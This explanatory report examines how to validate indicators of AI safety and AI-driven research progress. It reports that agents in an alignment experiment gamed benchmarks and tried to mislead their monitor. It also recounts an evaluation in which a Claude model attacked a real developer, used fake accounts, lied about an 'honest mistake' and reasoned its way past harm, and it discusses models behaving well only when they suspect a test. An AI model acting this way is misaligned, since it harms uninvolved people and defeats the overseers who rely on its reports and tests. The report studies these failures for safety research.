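Anthropic published this experiment in August 2026. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, were assigned to train small open models to misbehave less on public benchmarks. A deception benchmark is closer to the true outcome than PGR, the score from the weak-to-strong experiment. In that experiment, a method that scored well made no measurable difference to a production model. But a model that passes a deception benchmark may still behave differently when it has a hard task to finish. Another Claude model had shown this in July, when it attacked a real software developer during a British government evaluation.

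### Safety gap closed

Chen and colleagues measured success by how far training moved a model from its starting score towards a perfect score of 1. For a single benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of its gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the safety gap closed is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. The geometric mean penalises uneven results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

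| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it privately knows are false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
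| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
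| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Even the high figures leave a lot of misbehaviour. If a model deceived people in half of the test cases, closing 82% of the gap would still leave it deceiving them in 9%, which is far too often for a product.

The agents searched for methods in a loop:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure and shared their notes.
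2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour, and methods that didn't match their description.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. It disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
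5. The agents read one another's results and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents knew which benchmark scores they had to improve but never saw the test questions. Most agents refined methods that were already popular in the research literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

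Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in the field, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%.

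The comparison between the researchers and the agents is uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so luck also raised their result. Some human ideas scored zero only because they hurt the model's general abilities, a problem a researcher might have fixed on a second attempt.

The 20% is also an average over all the human proposals for deception, whereas the 85% comes from the best method in each run. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for about $4 an hour in running costs, compared with the $150 they paid the researchers, and that people could then refine them.

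A second, fairer comparison had agents start from a human idea in 30 runs and choose their own direction in another 30, with everything else the same. Both sets of runs did about equally well. For failures that already have good benchmarks and a large literature, the agents didn't seem to need a researcher to suggest a direction.

### Which transfer tests the methods passed

The experiment included more transfer tests than the weak-to-strong experiment. For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents. They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, plays the user and any software involved, and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

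| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Withheld benchmark | Top method better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri, with 1, 3 and 5 turns | Better on almost every failure and length |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Gains remained on all ten failures |
| Knowledge, mathematics, following instructions | No significant loss |
| Other capabilities | Not run |
| Further reinforcement learning on other tasks | Not run |
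| Agent work lasting days | Not run |
| Behaviour in real use | Not run |

Petri provides the best evidence of these. Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmark to help choose which of the leading methods to test further, but they didn't choose any of these methods by its Petri score. They also found that Petri scores improved as the agents' benchmark scores rose. A surrogate needs this kind of association between gains on two measures, though here both measures are tests. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

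The larger models are a weaker test than "4.7 times" suggests, because the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The lack of a test after later reinforcement learning may matter more in practice. Companies use reinforcement learning heavily to train models to finish difficult tasks, and this could undo an earlier fix.

After the runs, another monitor looked for cheating in 1,601 transcripts, one for each method. It found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of attempt. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

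The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and may have missed the same things. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write out its intentions in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. They took an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training and gave it to Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, to improve. Companies may want to use a trusted older model this way if future models become too capable for people to align directly.

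Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or increased its evaluation awareness. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

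This is a much better result on a commercial model than the weak-to-strong agents achieved. But the version that Sonnet 5 trained left 35% of the gap open and the released model left 28%, so Sonnet 5's version was a quarter further from a perfect score. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure, but that procedure also has to deal with behaviour outside the ten failures, such as political bias.

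The larger problem is that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was both the target and the measure of success. For the small models, Petri was a fresh test of methods that agents had developed on other benchmarks. A model could score well on Petri and still misbehave in situations unlike the ones Petri creates.

### The attack on a software developer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a case involving Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, the institute was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports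 that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network got software from the code-sharing site GitHub and looked for a project to attack. It chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge them to approve it.

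Another programmer noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. Mythos 5 used a fake account to vouch for its changes, called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. It stopped only when it reached its output limit. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

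The incident doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary customers, whose models have more safeguards. But it is valuable evidence about alignment because the institute was trying to measure hacking skill, not alignment, and the developer was real.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the developer a "persona", as though the institute had invented this person for the exercise. If the model was honestly mistaken, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with no internet access.

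When an agent's transcript gets too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers made such a summary of the July run, ending just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran the model from each version, letting it continue its task in some runs and asking it directly about the developer and the rules in others.

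With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This is a small experiment on a surrogate measure. Someone might reasonably judge a model's alignment by asking it whether an action is harmful, because that is far quicker than watching it work for hours. The added information greatly improved the model's answers but hardly changed its behaviour, so the intervention would have looked successful on a safety test made up of questions.

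The same gap appeared in other models. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the developer was not. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial.

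All the invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task, though they had no access to details of the training. If they are right, reading a model's reasoning becomes a less useful safeguard, because the reasoning will make harmful actions look acceptable. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

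### Why fewer attacks are hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues then checked whether the July attack was an isolated event. They used Petri to create 100 cybersecurity challenges, each starting after several failed attempts, and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
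|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
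| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Here, Mythos 5's attack rate was 60% and Opus 4.8's was 8%. Some of the difference may be an artefact of the test, because Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if those runs had continued. Anthropic's tests had also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but the overall rating gave little indication of a difference this large.

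The two zeros in the table have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, as an aligned model should.

A model might also do this just because it recognised an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often.

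Suppose two models attack in 60% of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. If one suspects a test in 2% of runs and the other in 98%, their measured attack rates will be 59% and 1%. In real use, both would still attack 60% of the time if neither suspected a test. In the worst case, training could produce a version of the surrogate paradox, in which test scores improve while behaviour in real use gets worse.

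According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models attacked less but differ over the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test. Both could be true, since a model can recognise that it is probably in a test and also have no inclination to attack.

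Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test may not separate the explanations, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that measurements of the model's internal activity showed signs of such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The runs with no suspicion may also involve different scenarios from the rest, so we can't assume they represent all runs.

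By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked because it thought that no real person was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such attacks seriously. Mythos 5 had also concluded, wrongly, that its target wasn't real.

Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. A model that attacks even though it suspects a simulation has at least broken the rules of its task, and it might also attack a real person it wrongly assumes is simulated. Good behaviour is weak evidence if the model suspects an alignment test, because it might behave differently without that suspicion.

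### Safety scores that track capability

An older problem, which arises even if models don't recognise tests, is that a safety score may largely reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it across many language models. Many followed it closely. A benchmark of truthfulness, for example, largely rewarded models for knowing more. Scores on others, including tests of sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks, did not rise with capability in this way.

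The title refers to the danger that a company will present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. A larger model would score higher on the truthfulness benchmark even if its developers had done nothing to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability and to prefer benchmarks that measure something other than capability.

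The August 2026 experiment largely avoids this problem because it compares each small model with itself before and after half an hour of training. Such a short session is unlikely to make a model much more capable in general. The problem can still affect comparisons between successive commercial models, which differ in both capability and alignment training.

In the institute's results, however, more capable models sometimes behaved worse. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and among OpenAI's three models the attack rate rose with each release, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this is partly because the more capable models could overcome obstacles that had stopped the earlier ones. A model can therefore have a low attack rate because it lacks skill, just as it can score high on truthfulness because it knows a lot.

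Alignment test scores may partly reflect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues note that newer Claude models could have lower attack rates because they are better at recognising tests. Adjusting for a general capability score wouldn't solve this, because two equally capable models may differ in how readily they suspect a test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

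Even a realistic test that no model recognises can miss failures that are rare. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model's failure rate is 0.3%, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%. A clean record in 1,000 tests therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. After *n* tests with no failures, the highest rate not ruled out at that level is about 3/*n*.

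| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Opus 5.5's clean record in 300 runs is thus compatible with an attack rate of up to 1% in the institute's scenarios. The true limit may be higher because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs would give no more information than 100, and the limit would be 3%. Given this uncertainty, the single attack by Mythos 5.1 in 300 runs doesn't show that it is less safe than Opus 5.5.

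The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the measured rate depends on which cases are counted. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, but found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts had shown signs of internet access. In the institute's July challenge, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs.

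A failure can be common in one situation but very rare overall. Suppose an agent faces a situation like the July challenge in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and misbehaves in 21% of those cases. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would have a 98% chance of finding no failures, but a million tasks would produce about 21 incidents.

Testers can find such failures much faster by creating the dangerous situation on purpose, as the institute did with its 100 scenarios, but they have to think of the situation first. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a main obstacle to automating alignment research, because agents can't train a model against a failure that no benchmark measures. Such a test also doesn't measure how often the failure happens in real use. To work that out from Mythos 5's 60%, a company would need to know how often its customers' agents get stuck on a task while they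 can access a stranger's software.

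## How an indicator of AI research progress could be validated

To validate an indicator as a surrogate, researchers need to know how a series of changes affected both the indicator and the true outcome. AI research has almost no such data. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives one rough estimate of the outcome for capability research, and the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gives one data point for alignment research. OpenAI concedes that the measures closest to research progress, such as how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks, are complex to develop and validate.

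The table lists designs that could supply more data. The times are rough guesses.

| Design | Intervention | Indicator | Outcome | Time needed | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or staggered access | A new model that some teams get first | Task speed, agents' success rate | Compute saved by each team's improvements | 3 to 6 months | Teams share tools and results |
| Natural experiment | An unplanned restriction | Experiments per person, agent spending | Progress of the restricted research | Several months | Other things change at the same time |
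| Planned transfer test | An alignment method | Score on small models | Production model's behaviour in use | A few months per batch | Companies test only the best-scoring methods |
| Recorded forecasts | Showing forecasters the indicator | Time horizon, counts of agent work | Measured pace of AI progress | 6 months to 3 years | Few questions and a vague outcome |
| Comparison across releases | Each new model | Rise in a benchmark or index | Speed-up of AI progress | Years | Too few releases |

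### A lottery for early access

Suppose a company gives a new model to its 12 research teams in random order, three immediately and three more every two weeks. Every team has the model within six weeks, and until then the waiting teams serve as a comparison group. Say each team used to run 10 experiments a week. In the second week, teams with the model run 15 and the others run 12, because everyone has just received more compute. The model therefore accounts for only 3 of the 5 extra experiments, although a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 5 to it.

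*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, shows the same bias. Before-and-after comparisons overstated AI's effect, while a common statistical method for staggered rollouts understated it by 8% to 16%. That method can be inaccurate because it also compares teams that adopted the tool late with teams that adopted it early, which may still be getting better at using it. Newer methods avoid such comparisons and recovered the true effects in the simulation.

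When adoption dates are not assigned at random, researchers have to use the dates people chose. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studies software projects that adopted coding agents in different months. A project may adopt agents just as its developers are becoming more ambitious, in which case its output might have grown even without the agents.

Compute causes a similar problem inside AI companies. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula from an earlier section, doubling research labour alone makes progress 1.46 times faster, but doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. An analyst who overlooked the extra compute would credit AI with the whole doubling. Tadepalli calculates that allowing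 for the growth in compute cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

The company could keep each team's compute fixed during the lottery, or run a separate lottery for extra compute. With separate lotteries, some teams would get only the model, some only the extra compute, some both and some neither, so the company could estimate what each contributes. If it included safety teams, it could also see whether the model helps them less than it helps capability teams. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking that difference, but warn that randomised comparisons take much more effort than benchmarks or surveys.

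Measuring the outcome is harder, because a team doesn't have its own rate of AI progress. The company could estimate how much compute each team's improvements save in reaching a fixed score, though it may need months to test them at full scale. The comparison would also understate the model's usefulness if an early team used the model to build a tool for everyone, because the waiting teams would speed up too.

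METR (2026) used a much cheaper method, a game in which staff imagined doing research with future models. If models with 17 times the time horizon of those of February 2026 made research three times faster, research speed would rise roughly with the time horizon to the power of 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would then make research about 1.3 times faster. When a task was well within the agents' abilities, players spent all their time trying to understand the results. The game is a good source of hypotheses, but it can't test them because the speed of imagined models can't be measured.

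### OpenAI's restrictions of July and August 2026

Companies sometimes change their researchers' access for other reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only some aspects of training stopped. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments.

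In the following week, the computing that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply the following shares, if the total before the change was 100:

| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
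| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction would not have shown up in total computing, while the figure for Astra alone would have suggested that research had more than halved. Neither figure measures progress, but OpenAI could compare the progress over the next few months of research that needed Astra with that of research that could switch to another model.

That comparison would still be biased because OpenAI didn't choose at random what to restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards.

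The episode does show how an indicator can rise while a company is restricting research. In the chart that Willison picked out, the median researcher's daily spending on agents was $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Researchers may have used agents to move their work to the new environments, or they may have got a better model, and the spending figures don't show which.

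The restrictions mostly affected the models that OpenAI was training, so they provide little evidence of how much agents help researchers. Another pause that July came closer to testing this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use exposed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI could compare the people who lost the model with colleagues who never had it, but it probably didn't choose the first users at random, and there may have been few of them.

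### Transfer tests planned in advance

Anthropic tested one agent-designed method on a production model because the method had scored well on small models. A test planned in advance would start with perhaps ten methods whose small-model scores range from poor to excellent. The company would write down what would count as success, then apply each method to a separate copy of a production model and keep one copy without any of them.

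The test must include poor methods, because if every method has a PGR between 0.90 and 0.97, the scores are too similar to show whether a higher PGR predicts a better production model. The test should also use a measure that the agents weren't trying to improve, unlike the trial in which Sonnet 5 worked directly on the Petri score. After that, the company could send a random share of ordinary work to each copy, with extra monitoring, and have people review suspicious behaviour.

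The test need not be too expensive, since Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But the result would apply to only one production model, and the company would have to repeat at least part of the test on the next one.

### Forecasts that can be scored later

Forecasts test an indicator without requiring a company to change anything. In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

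They measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

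The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then estimated how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians would rise to 20.5% and 18%, so this evidence would narrow the gap almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' views. Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long problems would be very informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

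These answers show how much forecasters think an indicator is worth. To find out whether they are right, someone has to score the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common method is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − result)<sup>2</sup>

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AI progress triples in speed, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and one of 8% scores 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.006. For a single event, the group whose forecast was closer to the result gets the better score, but this provides almost no evidence about the indicator.

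Many short-term forecasts would be more useful. Every three months, forecasters could predict how much each company's effective compute will grow over the next six months. A randomly chosen half would see the latest time horizons and counts of agent work. If their forecasts were more accurate, that would show the indicators have predictive value, but it wouldn't make them surrogates for judging a particular intervention.

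The forecasts also need a measurable outcome. METR's pilot relied on an imaginary panel of experts to decide when two models were equally capable. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that even Greenblatt's much lower forecast for 2026 isn't clearly wrong.

Dated forecasts are still valuable because they stay on record and anyone can check them against what happens. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would make human researchers dispensable before 2029. After the assessment, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

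### What six releases can show

Suppose a company measures how much each of six new models raises a benchmark score and how much each speeds up AI progress. The correlation between the two effects is 0.77, which looks impressive. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* releases is to convert it to a different scale:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))
95% interval for *z* = *z* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

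Here *z* is 1.02 and the margin is 1.13, so the interval runs from −0.11 to 2.15, which corresponds to correlations from −0.11 to 0.97. The benchmark could therefore be anything from useless to an almost perfect guide to a model's effect on progress.

| Releases | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.53 to 0.90 |
| 48 | 0.62 to 0.86 |

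Studying more researchers makes the estimate for each release more precise, but doesn't increase the number of releases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) had two years of internal data from a software company, but only three major models came out during the period covered by its records of AI use. The table's estimates are also optimistic because they treat releases as independent, although each model builds on the last.

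Companies could get more data points by testing other changes, such as capping agent spending or going back to last year's model. But an indicator that works for one kind of change may fail for another.

### Pooling companies

If four companies contributed six releases each, the interval would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.90. Pooling their releases assumes that a given gain on the indicator means the same thing at each company. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply a surrogate from one group of patients to another.

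AI companies may differ in this way. The table gives an invented example in which company B trains its models on problems that resemble the benchmark.

| | Gains in benchmark score from three releases | Speed-ups of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2, 3 and 4 points | 10%, 15% and 20% |
| Company B | 6, 7 and 8 points | 10%, 15% and 20% |

The benchmark predicts the speed-up perfectly within each company, but the correlation across all six releases is only 0.38. Giving each company its own baseline solves the problem here, but uses up some of the data. If the slopes also differed between companies, a company's own releases might be the only reliable basis for predicting its speed-up. A good check is to fit the relationship on three companies and see how well it predicts the fourth.

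Pooling has already lowered METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The companies also copy one another's ideas and often release models around the same time, so 24 releases provide less information than 24 independent experiments would.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a validated indicator doesn't determine when to act. That also depends on the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary pause, and the cost of a missed warning. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting is worthwhile when:

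*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

Suppose a company wants to act if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, and a missed warning would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm. It should act once the probability of a doubling exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Validation studies are needed to estimate this probability from the indicator. Suppose they show that the true acceleration is normally distributed around the indicator's reading, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The company should then act at a reading of 1.49.

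| Cost of a missed warning, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Act at a reading of (standard deviation 0.4) | Act at a reading of (standard deviation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 2.27 | 2.13 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 times | 20% | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.49 | 1.74 |

If missing a warning is worse than raising a false alarm, the company should act earlier when its indicator is less accurate. Better validation lets the company wait longer and avoid some false alarms without accepting more risk.

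METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. With a standard deviation of 0.4, there is a 47% chance that the true figure is above 2. At that probability, Anthropic should act if a missed warning is at least 1.13 times as bad as a false alarm.

The hardest part is agreeing on how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do. A company bears the burden of its own false alarms, while much of the harm from a missed warning could fall on everyone else, so a company that chooses its own threshold has reason to set it too high. The burden of acting on a warning depends on the response. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A restriction disrupts research less when researchers can use the compute for something else, as OpenAI's researchers did in August, but it also slows progress less.

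### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that companies are publishing metrics of automation without deciding what value would be excessive. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude does most of a task after a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result. Nobody has explained whether 26% is safe, or whether 60% would be. According to the paper, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, but it doesn't measure how much of the work people still understand.

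The paper proposes testing that understanding directly:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method.
2. They question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer.
3. For every important part of the work, at least one person must be able to explain it. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.
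4. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

Here too, rarer failures take a larger sample to detect. If staff would fail on 25% of the company's work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

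The rule will often flag a company where understanding is fairly good. With a 5% failure rate, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. That is acceptable if one failure leads only to closer scrutiny, as the paper intends, but a single failure would be a poor reason to stop all research.

An audit with a clear pass mark still needs validation, because it measures whether people can explain their work as a proxy for whether they would notice a dangerous mistake. A company could test whether the two are related by auditing randomly chosen work and later comparing the number of serious defects found in work that passed and work that failed.

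Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who doubts that any clear limit can capture the risk of an intelligence explosion: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes." Audits are vulnerable to the same problem, since staff could learn to explain their work well without checking it any more carefully.

### Whether validation would come too late

A company that releases six models a year would need four years to collect 24 data points, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. METR took almost four months to reach its verdict on Anthropic's July models alone.

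Some of the work could be much faster. Companies already have records of past rollouts, and a lottery for access to the next model would delay some teams by only a few weeks. Researchers also need much less evidence to reject a bad indicator than to confirm a good one. For example, a single experiment showed that Mythos 5's answers about whether an attack was harmful did not reliably predict whether it would attack.

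Companies can also act on an unvalidated indicator, as the FDA does when it grants a drug accelerated approval, provided they set the threshold to allow for the uncertainty.

None of this helps if the relationship changes. Data collected while agents assist researchers may not apply once agents can do all of the research. The studies would then be most useful for the next few models, and people would need other grounds for decisions about full automation.

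### Validation without publishing secrets

Companies most want to hide the data that would best validate these indicators. For example, Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from using most of METR's best evidence to test an indicator.

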